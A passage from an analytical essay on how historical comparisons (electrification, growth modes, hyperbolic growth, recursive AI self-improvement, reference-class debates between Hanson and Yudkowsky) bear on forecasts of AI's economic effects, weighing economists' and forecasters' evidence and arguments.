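Critics point out that AI can spread without the kind of construction that electricity required. Utilities had to build power stations and string wires, and factory owners had to replace buildings. Billions of people already own phones and computers, and a developer can give them all a better AI system overnight. On this view, the forty-year delay mostly reflects the cost and long life of factories, so it is weak evidence about software.

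Replying to their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access to AI removes one source of delay. But they think it has probably sped up the overall process only slightly, because having a tool is different from using it well. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

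The figure on thinking models also supports the critics' case. Narayanan and Kapoor report that their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. The slow adoption was partly a problem of product design, not just of people's habits, and OpenAI could fix that with a new release, whereas power companies could not rearrange their customers' factories.

A more ambitious reply is that AI can do much of the work of adoption itself. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and suggest a new way to organise the work, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. A sufficiently capable system could join a company much as a remote employee does, using the same email and documents as everyone else. The company might then need to reorganise no more than it does when it hires someone.

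Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the obstacles to adoption are often outside the technology. Earlier automation has already sped up many of the steps that AI could improve, and the remaining bottlenecks may depend on regulators or other people's decisions. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In law, if both sides use AI to produce more arguments, neither may be better off. They also note that OpenAI now sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that its systems can't yet manage their own adoption.

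Their answer is strongest where someone outside the firm has to give permission. Better AI would not by itself change a licensing law, though it might increase the pressure on legislators to change it. Their answer is weaker for unwritten knowledge, because an AI system that could learn a job as a new employee does, by watching and asking questions, would remove much of that obstacle.

AI might also have large effects before existing firms reorganise. In the 1920s manufacturers got much of the benefit of electricity by building new plants, and new companies designed around AI could similarly take customers from older ones. AI developers could move fastest, because they need to reorganise only themselves. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before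 February 2025. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the systems that other industries later adopt could be far more capable than today's.

Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks this possibility of self-improvement is central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their essay. In the guide, they explain that redesigning an AI system can't overcome limits outside it, such as the time a drug trial takes. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. That is a large concession, because the electricity comparison assumes that only people do the work of adapting to a new technology.

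### Users, hours and output

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. By comparison, 20% had used personal computers three years after their mass-market release. But most people used AI rarely, so only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours involved it. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%.

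Each of those gains is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate is evidently based on AI making people about 25% more productive while they use it. On the same assumption, if people used AI for 20% of their working hours, productivity would be 5% higher. If that gain took ten years, it would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. A 5% gain over a decade would be substantial for a rich economy, but American factories in the 1920s gained as much in a single year.

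AI use has grown a great deal since 2024. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, pointing out that the number of users apparently only doubled in the following year. That slower growth didn't last, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026.

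If that share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5% to 50% of factory power. But a firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee occasionally asks a chatbot a question, whereas the electricity figures measure the share of factory power that came from motors. The AI figure is closer to the share of factories with at least one electric motor, which would have been high long before productivity improved.

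Programming offers a better test because researchers can follow the work from the first line of code to the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Software releases rose by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Programmers still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. If AI speeds up only the coding, these other steps limit the gain, much as the old shafts and buildings limited the gain from the first electric motors.

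There is a similar gap between companies' use of AI and its effect on their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Both figures are self-reported, and the second doesn't measure whether the effect grew at companies that already had one. Companies may also pass the benefit to customers by lowering prices to compete, so flat profits don't rule out a gain in output.

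So far, the number of people using AI has grown much faster than its measured effects on output, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But their critics can accept the same figures, because these critics mostly expect the largest effects to come from systems more capable than today's. The history of electricity can't settle which side is right about the next decade. By 1910, electric motors had been spreading through factories for more than twenty years with little effect on productivity, and an economist could not have told from that record that productivity would surge about ten years later.

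## Has growth sped up before, and does that bear on AI?

Electrification raised productivity growth in American factories for about a decade. The farming and industrial revolutions were much larger changes. Some economists estimate that each made the whole human economy grow many times faster, and that the faster growth lasted. If so, people who expect AI to speed up growth in the same way can point to precedents.

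Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that world output, the value of everything the world produces, doubled between 2000 and 2019. Humanity's earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. Growth has clearly sped up since then, but the change may have come in a few distinct steps or along one continuous curve, and these two interpretations lead to different forecasts.

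### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson divides history into a few long periods, which he calls growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits these modes to estimates of world output over two million years. The table shows the doubling times from his May 2000 revision. The simpler of his two formulas adds the modes together. The one he preferred also lets a new mode replace the old one suddenly or gradually.

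| Growth mode | Doubling time, preferred formula | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | not needed | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

In the preferred formula, the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming one. If the next mode brought a similar speed-up, Hanson calculated, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks under the preferred formula, and every four years to under three weeks under the simple sum. He thought one way this could happen was for computers to replace most human labour.

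To estimate when the next mode might begin, Hanson assumed that output would double about as many times in the industrial mode as it had in an earlier one. The preferred formula then gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, or 2072 if he counted the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. A different way of counting gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most people who heard it would die before anyone could check it.

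Hanson tested his formulas by using only data up to 1900 to predict how much world output would grow by 2000. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold.

That formula has since been wrong in the other direction. In the formula, industry overtakes farming as the larger part of the economy around 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the two modes' rates, or between 5 and 6% a year. But world output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

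### One accelerating curve

Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to describe the same history with a single curve. He studied a kind of growth in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. The table compares two imaginary economies that each take 20 years to double for the first time. In one, every later doubling also takes 20 years, and in the other, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

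| Output, as a multiple of the start | Years needed, constant doubling time | Years needed, doubling time halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 35 |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 |

The second economy passes every finite size before year 40, because 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on never adds up to more than 40. The core of Roodman's model is the equation

growth rate = s × Y<sup>B</sup>

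where Y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the doubling time halves with each doubling, as in the table.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. He also included depreciation and random shocks, such as epidemics, so the model produces a range of possible histories. In the median history starting from 2019, output becomes infinite in 2047. Other choices of data gave 2041 and 2060.

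Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, since that would break the laws of physics. He thinks the result suggests that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look. It might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. In one of his simulations, the growing economy uses up its natural resources and output falls to zero.

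### Earlier laws of acceleration

People were making similar predictions long before anyone had these data. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal extraction was doubling. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That year has passed, and the world economy still grows by a few per cent a year.

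In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation like Roodman's to world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had instead slowed to about 1% a year by 2020. Hanson fitted the same kind of curve to world output, and that curve reached infinity in 2004.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that each technology improves exponentially and then levels off, but another replaces it, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He traces this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and projects it forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. That date hasn't arrived, but most of the predictions he made for 2019 failed.

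Kurzweil's law doesn't explain why a successor must be ready whenever a technology levels off. Fisher and Severini contrast his certainty with the caution of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks such a transformation is likely only if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

The date when the curve reaches infinity is fragile because it depends on the economy staying on the curve. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, his median date was 2031. Adding data from the next 19 years moved it to 2047.

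### Reasons to distrust the pattern

Researchers estimate world output in 10,000 BC by multiplying an estimated population by an assumed income, which Roodman sets at $400 a year per person for that date and earlier. He uses error margins of 100% for 10,000 BC and 75% for AD 1. The population estimates usually agree to within about 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because researchers have often copied or adjusted one another's figures.

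Roodman checked how much these errors matter by raising or lowering all the past figures in line with their uncertainty. His median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. The check is useful, but because it shifts the ancient figures together, it would not reveal a mistake about the shape of the curve, such as a long stagnation that the estimates have smoothed over.

There are also very few transitions to learn from. Hanson infers the size of the next speed-up from two changes in human history and one comparison with animal brains. Even the sizes of the two human speed-ups depend on the formula used. In the simple sum, industry grows 57 times as fast as farming, rather than 140 times. Roodman has more data points, but they all come from one history, and his model gives odds of about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup> that output never becomes infinite, which is more certainty than any set of estimates of ancient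 economies could justify.

Roodman's curve also fits the modern period poorly. Compared with the curve, growth was unusually fast in the nineteenth century and has been unusually slow since 1960. With B at 0.55, output would need to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 to become infinite in 2047. Much of the earlier acceleration came from population, which has stopped accelerating. When he fitted the model to population alone, the median date for it to become infinite was 2175.

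Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, through the arrival of railways, electricity and computers. A forecaster who relies on this record would expect AI to help maintain the usual rate, not multiply it. Roodman replies that economists have no simple theory of why growth per person has been so steady, so they can't rule out that the steadiness is temporary.

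Growth might even be slower than exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but only 1% a year once it reaches 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts fit this pattern too. But Philippon also finds that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so his account still allows for occasional speed-ups.

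The strongest evidence against continued acceleration is that the same rate of progress now takes more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of people working on it. Chip makers kept pace with Moore's law, but by the 2010s each doubling in the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had to grow that much to keep progress steady, so progress should slow if the effort stops growing.

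Roodman thinks this finding conflicts with his model less than it appears to. Growth can accelerate even if each idea is harder to find, provided that a larger economy supplies enough extra people and money to look for the next one. In recent decades, economic growth has not supplied enough extra people.

### AI that does the research

The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop between people and ideas. A larger population has more ideas, which improve production and so support a still larger population. Everyone can use a good idea at once, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a particular plough, so the benefit of an idea grows with the number of people. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to many extra people.

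In a second 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson argued that AI could restore the loop. A richer economy could build more computers and run more AIs as researchers, whose ideas would make it richer still. He defined explosive growth as at least 30% a year, which would double output in under three years. He found no good economic reason to dismiss the possibility of such growth this century.

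Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped found Mechanize, reviewed the case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). Standard economic models imply that doubling both workers and machines doubles output. If the larger economy also produces better ideas, output more than doubles. Investors could quickly double the number of AI workers, which they can't do with human workers. Erdil and Besiroglu then weighed nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks in production. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth would happen.

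AI research could have a faster feedback loop than the whole economy, because a company can use an improved AI system to develop the next one without waiting for the economy to grow. In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that if a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't follow, because even if AI does all the research, progress can slow down if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently harder to find.

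Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so feedback in itself is not new. AI would break with the past if its progress kept speeding up without any growth in human labour or in the computing power used for training. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Their test follows an improvement once around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

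return to research × gain in research effort × gain in capability > 1

The return to research is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. A system gains about 6.5 points on the index when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

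They have almost no direct evidence for that last quantity, so they make a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. With that estimate, the product is about 0.6, so the feedback adds to progress but can't by itself keep progress accelerating.

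This conclusion could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But one of the estimates they cite has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%.

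An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose AI had doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

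Even if the product passed 1, it might not stay above 1. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times more efficient would not quite double overall efficiency, because the other would still use as much as before. Researchers also need computing power to test new ideas, and better algorithms may not help much without more data. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but can pick only the low-hanging fruit.

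The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, but get better much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. Progress on AI tests would then speed up without a similar rise in economic growth.

### What the older history adds

Hanson has estimated the effect of AI both from past growth modes and by modelling an economy with machine intelligence directly. In the model, from a separate paper that a reader of his blog quotes, growth rose from 4.3% to 45% a year, so output doubled every 18 months. That doubling time is more than thirty times as long as the roughly two weeks he got from growth modes. A critic can examine the model's assumptions one at a time, whereas the two-week estimate depends on the next transition resembling the last few.

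The history of growth is good evidence that the growth rate of the past century isn't a fixed limit. It adds little to a direct argument about AI, because we can't learn from the spread of farming whether one more point on a capability index makes researchers 9% or 15% more productive. A forecaster also shouldn't count the long acceleration and the feedback loop as independent reasons to expect faster growth, because the loop is the main explanation for the acceleration.

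The record of research productivity is more useful because it measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, which the argument about AI depends on. But it covers human researchers in other fields, and AI companies could gather much more direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much more productive researchers become when they use a more capable model.

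## How should conflicting historical comparisons be weighed?

Until AI companies run trials of that kind, much of the argument about AI will rest on historical comparisons that conflict. Someone who compares AGI to electricity will expect it to take decades to change the economy, while someone who compares it to the atomic bomb can point out that Hiroshima was destroyed less than seven years after the discovery of fission. If AGI is like an unsolved mathematical conjecture, it has about a 6% chance of arriving in any given decade. If it is like fusion power, researchers may work on it for 75 years and still not know when they will finish.

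The comparisons to the bomb, the conjectures and fusion conflict, because all three concern the time needed to reach a goal. The comparison to electricity is largely compatible with the one to the bomb, because AGI could arrive abruptly and then spread slowly.

A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes may average them, as Davidson in effect did with his four. Suppose three classes imply a 2%, 6% and 40% chance of AGI within ten years. With equal weights, the average is 16%. If the forecaster gives the most optimistic class a weight of 10% and splits the rest equally, the average falls to about 8%. If that class gets 60% instead, the average rises to about 26%. The result depends mostly on the weight given to the most optimistic class, which the forecaster still has to choose on other grounds.

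### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this question since at least October 2005, when both wrote to a mailing list for futurists. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation and forget to check how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky (2005) replied in the same thread that no past situation is similar enough to AI to allow an outside view. He thought the method needs cases that are close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning that the same process produces them all and none affects the others.

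Hanson proposed a class anyway, consisting of events that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing like them had ever happened. Researchers could check how many of these events occurred and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find when he chose this class, and could as easily have chosen all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list of cases, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the cases that suited their thesis.

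Hanson answered that researchers can analyse any set of cases statistically, and that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement because the inside view is so often bad. He compared crude outside views to simple linear models, which often beat experts' intuition even though the world isn't linear. He also quoted Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's warning that people normally treat important decisions as unique, even when they could learn from similar ones.

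In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008), Hanson used past transitions to predict who would gain from the next one. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to everyone else. Hanson argued that the pioneers of a transition displace others less as the world becomes more interdependent and shares information more easily. He therefore expected only moderate inequality, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

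Yudkowsky replied the next day with an imaginary dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In it, Plato argues that the dead must return to life, just as people wake after sleeping. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. Each finds his own comparison obvious, and neither can show the other which resemblance matters.

The opponent then explains when he would trust each method. Engineers who understand every part of a design can calculate how it will behave, even for the first craft to land on the Moon. When many people have attempted the same task and been too optimistic, as with writing textbooks, their results are a better guide than a new plan. When a process is new and poorly understood, he thinks it is difficult to reason about its internal workings but hopeless to reason from surface resemblances.

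Plato's best reply is that we trust engineers' calculations because they have often been right before. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting how self-improving AI will behave. Yudkowsky's character partly accepts this, and says one should draw even tentative conclusions from such reasoning only when the evidence looks extremely lopsided. Hanson replied in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never called his outside view the only or best one. He thought inside and outside views were typically about equally valuable.

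Yudkowsky later named this problem "reference class tennis". *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes three classes that people had used for the arrival of superintelligent AI. One forum user put it among prophecies of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson put it among the transitions to farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will be far too conservative. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the class they chose.

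Yudkowsky also looked at the experiments behind the outside view's good reputation. In one, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they usually finished one day before. A forecaster who ignores such a student's latest plan and predicts from past essays has many similar cases to rely on. He denied that success in such cases is any evidence about a forecast based on animal brains, hunting, farming and industry.

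In the comments, Hanson said it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion, since he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He sees inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. At the outside end, people group cases by surface features that have proved useful, and at the inside end they use more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He suggested comparing these concepts, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving", by how reliable and ambiguous they are and how well earlier forecasters had done with them.

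Yudkowsky is right that the evidence from homework and textbooks doesn't carry over to a class of four transitions. But Hanson's question about track records also applies to Yudkowsky's own method, and he has no better answer to it. AGI has no good reference class, which is a reason to be less confident in every forecast of it, including those based on how AI might work. Hanson's forecast also depends on which class he chooses. According to AI Impacts, he also compared an AI boom with earlier ones, saw no obvious difference, and thought AI was probably at least a century away. Most of the dates he had calculated from growth modes were earlier than that.

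### One name for many methods

By 2021 people were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, listed the methods he had heard people call the outside view, based on his memory of hundreds of conversations. They included extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when AI will arrive was on both this list and his list of things people called the inside view.

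Kokotajlo estimated that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. His main complaint was that using the same term for other methods gives them a reputation that the evidence doesn't support. The experiments showed that past results can correct people's optimism, but not that a forecaster who feels that "things take longer than people expect" should double an estimate, or that strange-sounding claims are usually false. He recommended that people stop using the term and name their method, and he kept "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or weak similarities. By that standard, most historical comparisons with AGI are analogies.

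A critical reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", yet nobody proposes giving those up. The reviewer found the distinction useful and thought that asking people what they meant was enough. Another commenter thought the items on each of the longer lists still had something in common, because the "outside" methods involve looking for patterns and the "inside" ones involve looking for mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's proposal sensible but stood by his own. Either proposal would help a listener who hears "on the outside view, AGI is far away" find out whether the speaker is relying on fifty cases or a hunch.

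### What hand-picked cases can show

Real cases can mislead if someone chose them for their outcomes. In his reply to Aird, Kokotajlo defended using the airplane and the atomic bomb as examples, arguing that hand-picked cases are still useful if they come from a small enough set. If both are among the 100 most important technologies and each took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of those technologies did, however selectively someone chose the two. Anyone who had thought such surprises almost impossible should change their mind.

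The two cases show only that the rate is between 2%, if none of the other 98 technologies surprised people, and 100%, if all of them did. Estimating it requires examining the other 98, or at least a random sample of them. If a researcher drew 20 at random and found three surprises, the best estimate would be about 17 surprises in the whole hundred, counting the original two. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 37. Even so, the sample would be far better evidence about the rate than another ten famous examples.

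The minimum of 2% also depends on the list. If the airplane and the bomb come from a list of 1,000 technologies, the minimum is 0.2%. Kokotajlo admitted that he had no principled way to judge importance, and a dramatic surprise may make a technology seem more important. Applying the figure to AGI requires treating AGI as a typical member of the list.

Aird explained why searching for failed forecasts is a poor way to learn how often experts fail. If only 1% of 1,000 expert forecasts were badly wrong, there would still be ten failures, and a determined critic could easily find four. The critic would also find four if 99% of the forecasts were wrong, so finding them barely helps distinguish the two cases. But if someone drew four forecasts at random and all four were badly wrong, a 1% error rate would be almost impossible to believe, because at that rate such a draw would happen only about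 once in 100 million tries.

Records of the past are also incomplete, which distorts even an honest search. Suppose 100 teams pursue ambitious goals, 20 succeed and 80 give up. If historians know about all the successes but only ten of the failures, the success rate will look like 67% instead of 20%. Incomplete records can also make experts look worse than they were, because people remember their mistaken doubts and forget their correct ones. People still quote Newcomb's doubts about flying machines, but nobody quotes an engineer who correctly said in 1967 that human hibernation would not arrive by 2000.

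Hindsight makes the right comparison look more obvious than it was. Yudkowsky's character Plato says that we laugh at anyone who would predict a textbook's delay from delays in Christmas shopping only because we already know that textbooks run much later. The first person to write a textbook might have expected to finish early, reasoning that shoppers face crowds and traffic while authors control their own work. Similarly, the atomic bomb now looks like the natural example of a technology with a sharp threshold, but in 1933 Rutherford would have dismissed atomic power as a fantasy.

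### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that the debate about AI's future is largely a philosophical disagreement about how technology changes over time, and not only about which historical cases to use. They think technical knowledge of present systems can't settle it because AGI is still hypothetical.

They call one camp "transformationalists", who believe that continued AI development will profoundly change society. The strong version, where they place Kurzweil and the technology executives Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, treats this as inevitable. The weak version, which they associate with Bostrom, treats it as likely. They suspect the strong view still influences the weak one, because Bostrom relied on surveys whose respondents may have absorbed it. About 68% of those respondents came from conferences run by the people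 who made the surveys.

The "skeptics" are a looser group. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but expect a different curve. The physicist Theodore Modis, for example, thinks Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve, which eventually levels off, for endless exponential growth. Modis's own method has failed too, since in 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use it. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

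According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a position must answer three questions, at least implicitly. Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they recognise it? How far ahead is it reasonable to predict technology? Will new ideas overcome obstacles faster than obstacles appear, keep pace with them, or fall behind?

Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of argument on the transformationalists, who must show that AGI is possible and identifiable, that long-run history is a reliable guide, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The strong version of the transformationalist view also requires certainty about all three, which they consider closer to faith than to science. They add that belief in AGI can help bring it about, because companies and governments that think it is inevitable will race to build it first.

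A transformationalist could reply that confident skeptics also bear a burden of proof. If each of the three claims has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, there is about a 51% chance that all three are true. To lower that to 5%, a skeptic must give each claim only about a 37% chance, and must justify doing so. Someone who is 99% sure of transformation must be about 99.7% sure of each claim. By this reckoning, the burden grows with confidence in either direction and is heaviest for the strong version, as Fisher and Severini say.

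The transformationalist could also argue that not all three claims are necessary. A machine that does a lawyer's work would change the legal profession whether or not philosophers considered it intelligent. Progress also needs to continue only until someone builds AGI. Kurzweil answered Modis similarly, saying that they disagreed only about how long the curves would take to level off.

Researchers can measure whether ideas are getting harder to find and how much AI speeds up AI research, and both measurements bear directly on the third question. Fisher and Severini therefore go too far when they say that answers to the three questions cannot be scientifically proven, though no experiment will settle the whole course of technology.

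### Lessons from foreign policy

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, examines how American leaders reasoned from the past when making decisions, including the swine flu programme of 1976. After an outbreak at an army base, officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but no pandemic came, and the government stopped the programme after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

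Neustadt and May recommend separating what is known from what is unclear and what is presumed, then listing the likenesses and differences between the past case and the present one. They also recommend asking what new information would change officials' minds. Russell Alexander, a public health expert, asked this before the vaccination programme began, but nobody pursued the question at the time.

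Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) studies the American decisions to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. Many officials compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had saved the South. George Ball, a senior diplomat, compared it with France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 and expected the United States to fail as well. He also listed ways Vietnam differed from Korea, but did not persuade his colleagues. Khong argues that such comparisons shaped which options officials thought would work, and were not just a way to defend choices they had already made. He found that people tend to pick analogies for their surface similarities and keep them despite contrary evidence.

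Vietnam is a famous failure, so it can't show how often analogies mislead. But like AI forecasters, the officials had two plausible precedents with opposite implications and no agreed way to choose between them. Ball's list of differences at least gave his colleagues specific claims to check.

### Testing a comparison

Readers can start to weigh a historical comparison with AI by asking what mechanism the two cases share, beyond a label such as "revolutionary technology". The comparison with electricity is useful to the extent that firms must reorganise to benefit from AI, as factory owners had to with electricity. The comparison with a chain reaction depends on whether each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size.

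A comparison also deserves more weight if its author stated a rule for including cases and listed everything that meets it before checking the outcomes. Sempere came close to this when he took his technologies from an existing list. A reader can test a less careful comparison by looking for a case that fits the author's description but ended differently. For example, anyone who cites the Manhattan Project to show that a determined effort can succeed quickly should also explain why fusion, which governments have funded for decades, doesn't count.

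The outcome should be measurable. "AI will be as important as electricity" could come true in 2030 or 2080, and people could still disagree about whether it had. A claim that AI will raise American output per hour by 5% a year for five years is much easier to check, and a reader can compare it directly with electricity's effect in the 1920s.

Finally, a reader can ask the author Alexander's question. Someone who relies on the history of electricity might agree to abandon the comparison if productivity surged across many industries before firms had reorganised. Someone who expects a chain reaction might agree to abandon theirs if AI had done nearly all the work of AI research for two years without progress speeding up. Both would need to name the measure and the date in advance, because otherwise they could explain away a disappointing result by choosing a new comparison.
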